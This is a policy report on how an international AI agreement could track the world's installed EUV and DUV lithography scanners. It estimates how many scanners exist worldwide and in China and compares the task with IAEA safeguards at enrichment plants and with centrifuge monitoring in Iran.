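# Safeguards for the World's Installed EUV and DUV Lithography Machines

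## What lithography scanners are and why a treaty would track them

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, one small field at a time. Chip factories, or fabs, use scanners to build up modern chips layer by layer, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all of the advanced machines. The processors that train and run large AI models are among the hardest chips to print, so some proposals for an international agreement on AI would track scanners as well as chips, using methods borrowed from nuclear inspection. Under nuclear safeguards, an outside body uses declarations, measurements and inspections to check that a state has not diverted declared material or equipment. Scanner safeguards would do the same for the installed base, which means every scanner already delivered to a customer.

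### How a scanner prints a pattern

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a scanner as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, or reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the pattern and focus it on a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals called photoresist. The image covers only one part of the wafer, called a field, so a moving stage shifts the wafer and the machine prints the next copy, until the pattern fills the wafer. Exposing the whole wafer once is called a pass. Other machines then develop the resist and etch or deposit material along the pattern, and the wafer returns to a scanner for the next layer. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares the process to developing a photograph and notes that a finished circuit takes dozens of rounds. Each layer has to line up accurately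 with the one before, and engineers call the accuracy of that alignment overlay.

The kinds of scanner differ mainly in the light they use. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use gas lasers, which produce a wavelength of 248 nanometres (nm) with krypton and fluorine, or 193 nm with argon and fluorine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light, and ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how they make it from molten tin. A generator shoots out droplets of the tin, about 25 microns across, at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, a stronger pulse vaporises it, and the resulting plasma emits EUV light. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second.

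Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner steers it with mirrors in a vacuum chamber, whereas a DUV scanner uses lenses. DUV scanners are either dry, with an air gap between the last lens and the wafer, or immersion, with a layer of water filling that gap. The water lets the optics focus light at steeper angles than air allows.

### How small a scanner can print

A single equation, the Rayleigh criterion, relates these choices to the size of what a scanner can print:

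CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process that affects resolution, such as how light strikes the mask. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k₁.

ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* lists an NA of 1.35 for an immersion scanner and says an NA above 1 would be impossible without the water. The floor is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm for its immersion machine, which puts k₁ at 0.27, very close to the limit. For a standard EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33, the floor is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm. Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE* lists 13 nm for one such machine, a k₁ of 0.32. EUV therefore prints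 features about a third the size of an immersion scanner's, and its k₁ has more room to improve. ASML's newest EUV optics, with an NA of 0.55, lower the floor to about 6 nm. A dry scanner using 193 nm light cannot get below roughly 48 nm even in theory, and ASML says dry machines using 248 nm light reach about 80 nm in practice.

Immersion scanners had reached their resolution limit by 2007. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) lists an NA of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm for that machine. Later models are faster and have better overlay. The XT:1900i printed 131 wafers an hour with a single-machine overlay of 4.6 nm, while ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists 295 wafers an hour and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists an overlay of 0.9 nm. An inspector therefore could not dismiss an immersion scanner just because it is old. The inspector also could not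 rely on the model number at delivery, because ASML's *DUV lithography systems* advertises packages that can bring any NXT machine up to the latest technology.

### Multi-patterning

Immersion scanners can be used to make AI chips through multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several patterning steps. With a resolution of 38 nm, a single exposure can print lines that repeat every 76 nm (38 nm of line and 38 nm of gap), but the tightest wiring on a "7 nm" generation chip repeats about every 40 nm. (Generation names like "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels that no longer match any one dimension on the chip.)

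In the simplest form of multiple patterning, engineers split the layer across two masks, each with its lines twice as far apart as the finished chip requires. The scanner prints one set of lines, an etching machine fixes it in place, and the scanner prints the other set in between. Lines that could repeat every 76 nm now repeat every 38. Lines and gaps are now about 19 nm wide, so an overlay error (a misalignment between the two sets) of 4.6 nm would use up about a quarter of a gap, while an error of 0.9 nm would use up about a twentieth. In another variant, engineers grow a film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two lines where there was one. This saves exposures but requires more etching and deposition, so the number of passes per wafer depends partly on the fab's recipe.

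Either way, making advanced chips without EUV takes much more scanner time, costs more and yields fewer working chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank paper that argues for tighter export controls, puts the number of lithography steps for a 7 nm chip at more than 80. An immersion scanner must expose each of the chip's finest layers, about a dozen in all, two to four times, while an EUV scanner could expose each one once. The paper estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses with EUV. Each added step also increases the chance of ruining the wafer. For the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, the paper cites costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 percent, or one working chip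 in five.

SMIC nonetheless produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV scanners, and its main customer, Huawei, builds AI processors from such chips. These costs would deter most commercial firms. They would matter much less to a government that had decided to break a treaty, which might accept one working chip in every five if the alternative was no chips. An agreement that tracked only EUV machines would miss chips made this way with DUV machines.

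The extra passes help a verifier because they make scanner time scarce, so a count of scanners gives an upper limit on how many chips a country can make. The American Enterprise Institute's paper rates the immersion machines that China mostly buys at 275 wafers an hour or more, and derives a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year for each machine. ASML says its latest models have come close to that, with over 6,000 wafers a day, or about 2.2 million a year. If the dozen critical layers take 24 to 48 passes, one scanner that did nothing else could serve at most 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year. Real output would be lower, since machines stop for maintenance and some wafers fail.

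### Why scanners are a good thing to count

Fabs use many kinds of specialised machine, but scanners stand out because so few companies can make them. ASML has all of the EUV market and, by the American Enterprise Institute's count, 90 percent of immersion shipments. Japan's Nikon also makes immersion scanners, while Canon makes only dry ones. Chinese entrants are still at an early stage, with SMIC testing a domestic immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable and that chipmakers have trouble fitting new ones into their production. Scanners are also hard to lose track of. According to VerWey, an EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers.

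Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the number of AI chips, or to keep them all in monitored data centres. Inspectors can count the output of declared fabs, but a state that wanted more chips could build an undeclared one. That fab would need scanners, which would have to come from an existing fab, the second-hand market, a new order or a domestic maker. If an outside body already knew where every capable scanner was, a scanner taken from either of the first two sources would be missing from its recorded location. Location records would not expose a declared fab that secretly made AI chips alongside its phone chips, because its scanners would stay in place. To detect that, inspectors would need evidence of what the scanners had been used to make.

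How much tracking scanners would add is disputed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too big and complex. As the amount of computing power needed for a violation shrinks, they expect hidden data centres to become undetectable well before hidden fabs do. If they are right, tracking scanners is not the most urgent task, though they say it would strengthen controls on fabs as that amount falls.

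The argument for starting earlier rests on how long the equipment lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, while manufacturing capacity keeps producing them for many. They worry that a country could join an agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw. The country would not need a secret fab to do this, and satellite images of the fab would not help much. It would help to know beforehand how many scanners the country had, and of what kind.

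### What the published proposals contain

That same text has the most detailed rules on selling such machines. It is a draft treaty from November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" includes lithography by name. Article VI, on monitoring chip production, forbids parties from selling or transferring this equipment unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the deal. Sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, but sales of the equipment need consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block a sale. For states outside the treaty, the presumption is denial. The notes to the article suggest monitoring "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines".

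The draft barely covers scanners already in place. For AI chips, Article V requires a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, an update at least every 90 days, two weeks' notice before any move and a certificate when a chip is destroyed. It has no equivalent for scanners. Article VI provides for monitoring at fabs that make or could make AI chips, but it leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. It also lets parties trade equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips, although an immersion scanner can print either. Unless the annex classed scanners by what they can print, a buyer could order one for phone processors and avoid the strict rule on equipment for AI chips.

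Earlier work mostly treats scanners as evidence for fab inspectors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list fab inspections among ten methods and discuss lithography in a few sentences. They write that an inspector who finds EUV machines can tell fairly easily what kinds of chip the site could make, and that the number of lithography machines helps bound how many chips it could make. They foresee a state evading inspection by hiding this capacity, but do not say how inspectors would find it.

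*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Inspectors would count chips at fabs or data centres, and cameras or on-chip devices would then keep track of them. The same reasoning would carry over to scanners, whose supply chain is narrower still, but the paper applies it to chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, concentrates on proving what computations a data centre has run. It has twelve appendices, but no heading in its table of contents mentions fabs or lithography.

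A few other papers address who should get the machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting access to EUV scanners among its measures, along with monitoring for new fabs and verifiably shutting existing ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts EUV systems in its top tier of controlled hardware and proposes audits, inspections, and barcodes or radio tags to track parts through the supply chain. *The Closing Window* (2026) would allow chipmaking equipment to go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. In the Dutch press, *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* (van Gerven, 2026) responds to an opinion piece proposing that ASML sell its best scanners only to organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven argues that only international agreements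 can meaningfully limit AI. Rules about who can buy scanners also don't cover the ones buyers already have, and China alone has several hundred DUV machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Two include export controls on fab equipment, and three include fab inspections. Their table has a row for a registry of chip locations, which seven of the eight proposals...

fill, and no row for a registry of scanners. The nearest thing to one is older than most of these papers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches in an appendix how inspectors might verify national accounts of AI chips, and extends the idea to chipmaking machines: states would declare them, inspectors would look for undeclared ones, and someone would watch suppliers' sales for signs of a secret fab.

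## How many scanners exist and where they are

Inspectors could only check declarations of scanners if they had some idea of how many to expect. ASML has given a total for EUV machines. Analysts have to estimate the numbers for the other classes from sales figures, and these estimates are much less certain.

### EUV scanners

An internal ASML presentation lists 314 EUV systems operating worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. Bloomberg described the presentation in June 2026, after US officials suggested that an EUV scanner might have reached China. ASML was defending itself at the time, so it had a reason to sound certain. But it is also best placed to know, since it built every one of these machines and says customers cannot move one without its help.

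The two figures imply that ASML has put about 340 EUV scanners into use. ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, lists 44 EUV systems sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The other scanners, about 248, must date from before 2024 or from the first half of 2026. If about 30 of them arrived in 2026, roughly 220 are from 2023 or earlier.

Adding up every year's sales would probably not give exactly 340, because ASML's sales records don't exactly match the machines in fabs. SMIC, for example, bought an EUV scanner that never left the Netherlands. Timing also matters. ASML's newest EUV machines are the "High-NA" scanners, which have 0.55 NA optics. ASML recorded two as sold in 2024, four in 2025, two in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futunn's transcript of its investor call, and one in the second quarter, for a total of nine by the end of June. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects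 High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* counts thirteen: ten running at four customers and three being shipped or installed. Some of the extra four may be later sales, but a machine can also be in a fab for some time before ASML records it as sold. An inspector would want to count it from the day it left the factory.

The number of EUV scanners is growing quickly. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and is looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. In the October *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), ASML's chief executive says that even these increases will not meet demand.

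The same executive describes shipping 65 systems as an increase of more than 50 percent on 2025. That would be 35 percent more than all 48 EUV sales in 2025, but 48 percent more than the 44 standard machines, so the 65 probably leaves out High-NA scanners and the true total for 2026 is probably a few higher. If ASML meets its plans and retires few machines, the 314 EUV scanners would become roughly 350 by the end of 2026, 435 a year later and 545 by the end of 2028. A registry set up in mid-2026 would then have to cover over 70 percent more EUV scanners by the end of 2028.

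It is less clear how many of these machines each owner has. The main buyers are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel in the United States. A blog post, *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026), reports that South Korea provided 45 percent of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That would be about €3.9 billion, but it's hard to convert this into a number of machines. It would pay for about 20 EUV scanners at €200 million each, 60 immersion scanners at €65 million each, or a mix of both along with servicing and upgrades.

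Upgrades also complicate estimates of the number of scanners based on revenue. ASML says that upgrades to EUV machines already in the field moved a substantial part of its 2025 EUV income from system sales to its service business. Dividing EUV system revenue by a typical machine price would miss these upgrades, while using ASML's total revenue would count them as new machines.

### Immersion scanners worldwide

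ASML sold 129 immersion scanners in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and 131 in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. It has capacity for around 130 in 2026 and plans the same percentage increases as for EUV, which would mean about 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028. A registry of both EUV and immersion scanners would have to add about 195 new machines in 2026, 255 in 2027 and perhaps 330 in 2028.

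There is no equivalent of the 314 for immersion scanners, so any worldwide total is a rough guess. ASML has sold capable immersion machines since at least 2007. If it averaged half its present rate through 2023, it delivered about 1,100 in those 17 years, and sales since then would bring the total to around 1,400. Some of those machines will have been scrapped, and the assumed average could easily be wrong by a third. A range of 1,000 to 1,500 seems reasonable, which is precise enough to plan the size of a registry but not for an inspector to tell whether 20 machines were missing.

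Nikon's machines add to the uncertainty. The American Enterprise Institute credits ASML with 90 percent of immersion shipments, while AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives it 98.7 percent. ASML sells 129 immersion machines a year, so a 90 percent share leaves about 14 a year for other makers, while a 98.7 percent share leaves about two. Over a couple of decades, Nikon's total could be anywhere from a few dozen scanners to a few hundred. Some of them are probably in China. A supply chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* says that most production lines there use ASML or Nikon machines, often older models.

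### China's immersion scanners

China matters most here because it has no EUV scanners and has bought so many immersion DUV scanners. The most cited estimate is 343, from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to end all immersion sales to China. Shilov (2026) reported the figure for Tom's Hardware on 5 October in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gave the breakdown a day later.

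By that account, 270 of the 343 scanners in Chinese fabs are ASML's NXT:1980i, 22 are the newer NXT:2050i, and six are the NXT:2000i. These total 298 (WinFuture gives 296), leaving 45 of unspecified types. CTS estimates that Chinese firms bought 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, so more than half of the 343 arrived in those two years.

The figure of 343 counts machines delivered since 2012, and WinFuture notes that nobody knows how many of the most capable ones still run. Other writers often omit this caveat when they use the number. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, cites the Tom's Hardware story for the stronger claim that China relies on 343 machines for advanced chipmaking. Many of these scanners could print 7 nm chips, but chipmakers bought some of them for less demanding work.

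A November article in *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer, gives a similar figure of 350 immersion scanners in operation and values them at over $25 billion. It does not explain where the estimate comes from. The article appeared seven weeks after the CTS figure and may be repeating that number rounded up, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as independent estimates.

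The AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, which provides a partial check on CTS's figures. The 180 must be immersion scanners, since ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone and China was a very large customer. If 90 of them arrived in 2024, the other 90 arrived from 2021 to 2023. CTS's figures allow for up to 164 deliveries from 2012 to 2023, so the two accounts are compatible if China received about 74 scanners from 2012 to 2020.

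### How analysts make these estimates

The American Enterprise Institute used the usual method for its 2024 estimate, multiplying the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide by China's 70 percent share to get about 90. TrendForce attributes the same share to CNAS. CTS also gives 90 for that year, but it may have used the same inputs, in which case the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

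The estimate depends on whether the 70 percent is a share of ASML's revenue from immersion scanners or a share of the machines, because China mostly buys an older and cheaper model. If it is a share of revenue and the machines sold to China cost 20 percent less than the others, China's share of machines would be about 74 percent, or 96 scanners instead of 90. Repeating an error of that size for several years would leave a couple of dozen machines uncounted.

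Prices can also be used to check the totals. CTS estimates that Chinese firms paid more than €11.6 billion for the 179 scanners they bought in 2024 and 2025, or about €65 million each. China accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales in 2025, or some €8.1 billion. At €65 million each, that year's 89 scanners would account for €5.8 billion, leaving €2.3 billion for China's dry scanners and measuring machines, which seems plausible. But the check is loose, since ten more or fewer immersion scanners would change the total by only €0.65 billion.

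Customs data can help count scanners when company reports are vague. Import records give the value of machines arriving from a particular country, and often the quantity, but tariff categories cover more than immersion scanners, so analysts have to guess a machine's type from its price. One scanner can also arrive in several shipments (an EUV machine needs more than one plane), so the number of customs entries may not match the number of machines.

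The difference between Chinese companies and companies in China also complicates all of these methods. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have fabs in China, and sales figures by destination would include scanners delivered to those fabs. A treaty would probably assign a scanner to the country where it is located, while an analyst of export controls may care more about who owns it. Adding up sales of new and used machines over the years also counts some machines twice, because a used scanner was already part of the installed base. In the first half of 2026, ASML sold 153 new lithography systems and 17 used ones.

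The Dutch government could produce a better count than any of these estimates. It has required export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners since 2023, and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024. Its licence records should therefore identify many of the machines that went to China most recently, although they would not show which ones are still running or where they are now.

There is little public information on which Chinese firms have the most scanners. Some indication of the main owners comes from the MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill that would press allies to stop selling immersion scanners to China and restrict servicing there. The bill targets SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. Many of the scanners probably belong to firms with state owners, since state-owned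 enterprises provided most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

Sales to China have slowed since then, but by less than the drop in China's share of ASML's sales. That share fell from 33 percent in 2025 to about 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker*, and ASML expects around 20 percent for the full year. ASML's total sales are growing by 36 percent, however, so 20 percent of its 2026 sales would be about €8.9 billion, compared with €10.8 billion for China's 33 percent in 2025.

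China is also starting to make its own immersion scanners, which would not appear in ASML's records. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names Shanghai Aishengna as the leading producer, with the first deliveries to major chipmakers due in 2026. Five machines are planned for 2026 and, according to Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, twenty for 2027. Chiu does not think the machines are ready for production yet. Inspectors would still need to count them at the factory, because no foreign supplier could provide a list.

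### Dry DUV and older scanners

A much larger figure for China, 1,400, comes from Shen Bo, the head of ASML's Chinese business, who spoke to local media at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2023. neo_english (2023), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, gives it as the number of ASML machines installed in the country. SemiWiki reports more fully that Shen expected "photolithography machines plus measurement machines" to reach nearly 1,400 by the end of that year. The figure is probably accurate because it comes from the company itself, but it covers much more than scanners.

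ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*, and 327 of them, or 61 percent, were lithography machines. If the same proportion held for the roughly 1,400 ASML systems in China, about 850 of those were lithography machines. Subtracting the 164 or so immersion scanners delivered by then leaves nearly 700 dry and older machines. The proportion may well have been different in China or in earlier years, so the real number could be a few hundred higher or lower. Liang and Hsiao, in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, expected that most of the 1,400 would not be used for advanced chips.

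Some reports of Shen's interviews wrongly said that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025. According to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023), the figure was a mistranslation of ASML's target for how many DUV machines it could make each year for the whole world.

ASML's worldwide sales of dry and older machines, calculated as its DUV total minus immersion scanners, fell from 245 in 2024 to 148 in 2025. The DUV total includes "i-line" machines, which use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp and are not strictly DUV. At 150 a year for 20 years, ASML alone would have delivered 3,000. Old models such as its PAS 5500 can run for decades, and Nikon and Canon have sold many similar machines. Canon won large i-line orders from TSMC during the Covid pandemic, when ASML could not supply enough. There are therefore probably several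 thousand dry and older machines worldwide, spread over far more fabs and countries than the EUV fleet.

Some lithography machines print the connections used to package finished chips, rather than making the chips themselves. AMIES, a Chinese company spun off from the scanner maker SMEE, claims to have installed 500 machines, mainly for this kind of work. A treaty that required states to declare every "lithography machine" would include all of these. A treaty limited to EUV and immersion scanners would cover perhaps 1,300 to 1,800 machines, including nearly all that can make advanced chips.

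The table gives the best available figure for each class. The ranges for immersion scanners outside China and for dry machines are rough calculations from sales rates.

| Class | Number | Location | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 314 operating and 26 retired in mid-2026 | Mainly Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; none in China | High for the total, low for the split between countries |
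| Immersion, in China | About 340 delivered from 2012 to early 2026 | SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and others | Medium for deliveries, low for how many still run |
| Immersion, elsewhere | Roughly 650 to 1,150 | Mainly the countries with EUV scanners, plus Japan, Singapore and Europe | Low |
| Immersion, Chinese-made | Five planned for 2026 | China | Low |
| Dry DUV and i-line, in China | About 700 from ASML at the end of 2023, plus Nikon and Canon machines | Many fabs, mostly making older kinds of chip | Low |
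| Dry DUV and i-line, worldwide | Several thousand | Most countries that make chips | Very low |

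## What nuclear safeguards do at enrichment plants and what carries over

The usual model for scanner safeguards is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Of the plants it inspects, uranium enrichment plants are the most like fabs. Both use specialised machines that can make a permitted product or a forbidden one, and both have owners with trade secrets to protect.

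An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, above the 0.7 percent found in nature. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas from steel cylinders through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges connected in groups called cascades. Enriched gas (the product) goes into one set of cylinders and depleted gas (the tails) into another. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, but the same centrifuges can enrich it to 20 percent or more. The IAEA classes uranium at that level as high enriched uranium, which a state could use in a weapon without enriching it further.

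### How inspectors check a centrifuge plant

Inspectors look for diversion of declared uranium, production of extra enriched uranium from undeclared feed, and enrichment above the declared level. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a guide for designers and operators, describes how they do it.

A state must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant, and must update it whenever the plant changes. Inspectors visit during construction and walk through the building, looking for features that are not on the detailed plans. They also list the essential equipment, such as centrifuges, vacuum pumps and specialised power supplies. The IAEA treats the plant as able to enrich uranium from the day this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that it is gone or unusable.

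Once the plant is running, inspectors check the operator's accounts with a material balance. The uranium that went in should equal the uranium that came out plus whatever is still inside. They calculate the balance for both total uranium and uranium-235, because enrichment moves uranium-235 between streams without creating any. They verify the whole inventory once a year and visit in between, often monthly. Every cylinder that enters or leaves should be available for checking, and inspectors aim to verify at least 20 percent of the flow, chosen at random.

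The sum never comes out exactly, because scales have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipes. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for" and have to judge statistically whether measurement error could explain it. An operator who took a very small amount from each cylinder might stay within that error for some time.

Seals and cameras cover the periods between visits. If a cylinder's seal is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls such an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

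The cascade halls were harder to open to inspectors, because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and useful for making nuclear weapons. In November 1980, six holders of the technology began working out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. This took two and a half years, according to Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. They agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which lets inspectors enter the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times. Inside, inspectors look for new pipes, valves and places to withdraw gas. The operator can route inspectors around sensitive equipment and, where that is not enough, cover it with curtains.

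Since 1996 inspectors have also taken environmental samples in the halls. Tiny particles of uranium settle on surfaces, and a laboratory can measure how enriched they are. A plant that had secretly made highly enriched uranium would probably have left particles of it behind.

Inspectors can now do some of their checking remotely. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at the Georges Besse II plant in France that gives inspectors the weights of the cylinders connected to the process every ten minutes. The operator and the inspectorates limited the frequency because a continuous feed could have revealed commercial and technical secrets. The IAEA cut its inspection days there by 60 percent, but Euratom kept its inspections at the same level, and the IAEA relies on some of that work. Unannounced visits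 also continued, because inspectors still have to confirm that the data are genuine.

All of these measures apply to declared plants. In the 1990s, after secret nuclear work was discovered in states that already had full safeguards agreements, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol. A state can adopt it on top of its main agreement. The state then has to report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and exports of specified equipment, and give inspectors access to more places. The aim is to check that the state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

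### Significant quantities and timeliness

Inspection effort depends on how much material could be enough for a nuclear explosive and how quickly a state could use it. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 percent. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* disputes them, repeating an earlier argument for dividing the figures for plutonium and high enriched uranium by about eight.

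The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion. It depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates the conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or high enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for plutonium or high enriched uranium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. The traditional goals are one month for plutonium and high enriched uranium, three months if they are in spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium.

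### Tracking centrifuge parts in Iran

Ordinary nuclear safeguards mostly track uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers also required inspectors to track centrifuges, which makes it the closest precedent for tracking lithography scanners.

It did this through rotor tubes, which spin inside the centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between the tubes. In the IR-1, Iran's basic model, the rotors are 40 cm long and 10.5 cm wide, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so an inspector who can account for every tube knows the maximum number of centrifuges Iran could have, including any in secret plants.

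The terms are in *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, as published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows and report every change. Inspectors could count and number these parts, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the equipment that made the parts, such as flow-forming machines, and let the IAEA monitor it continuously. These measures were to last 20 years. Spare centrifuges had to stay in monitored storage, and Iran could take them out only to replace broken ones. It could make more IR-1 centrifuges only once the spare stock had fallen to 500, and then no faster than its existing machines were failing.

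Iran stopped applying these measures on 23 February 2021. It let the cameras keep running and kept the recordings in Iran under seal, so that the IAEA could use them to fill in the gap if the deal resumed. That June, an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras. Inspectors saw four of the cameras in September, and Bloomberg (2021) reported that one was destroyed and its recording unit was missing. The IAEA installed new cameras in December but could not be certain that the workshop had made no parts in the meantime.

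A transfer in April 2022 went better. Iran wanted to use some sealed machines at Natanz to make rotor tubes and bellows. Inspectors installed cameras before removing the seals, so the machines were always either sealed or on camera (IAEA, 2022).

In June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove the 27 cameras installed under the nuclear deal (JCPOA). About 40 others stayed because they were part of Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that the agency could already no longer recover a full record of rotor and bellows production because of the data lost at Karaj. If the cameras were back within three to four weeks, the agency might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the rest of its data. After that, it would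 need much stricter inspections. IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and send them to unknown locations, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*.

Since then inspectors have lost access to whole plants. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It has still not let the IAEA inspect the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have also not returned to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. War is the more immediate reason for this, but inspectors also lack a full record of the centrifuges Iran has built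 since 2021, so they cannot work out how many might be at the new plant.

Iran's case was difficult partly because it made its own rotors, so it could add an unknown number of centrifuges during a few months without monitoring. If a state bought all its scanners from ASML, inspectors could use the company's delivery records to count the machines again after a gap. They could not do this for Chinese-made scanners. If inspectors could not monitor Shanghai Aishengna's factory for six months, they would not know how many scanners it had made, the same problem they had with rotors at Karaj.

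### What carries over to scanners

The table matches each nuclear measure with its nearest equivalent for scanners.

| Nuclear measure | Equivalent for scanners | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Design information and essential equipment list | Fab floor plans showing each scanner's position and serial number | Well |
| Annual inventory | A count of scanners | Very well |
| Material balance | Passes logged against wafers declared | Poorly |
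| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras on scanners and fab exits | Well for location, poorly for use |
| Unannounced access to cascade halls | Unannounced visits to fabs along agreed routes | Fairly well |
| Environmental sampling | None | Not at all |
| Data from the operator's instruments | Data from the scanner | Partly |
| Additional Protocol | Trade reports and visits to sites with no declared scanners | Fairly well |
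| Rotor and bellows monitoring | Numbered scanner parts and monitoring of scanner factories | Well |

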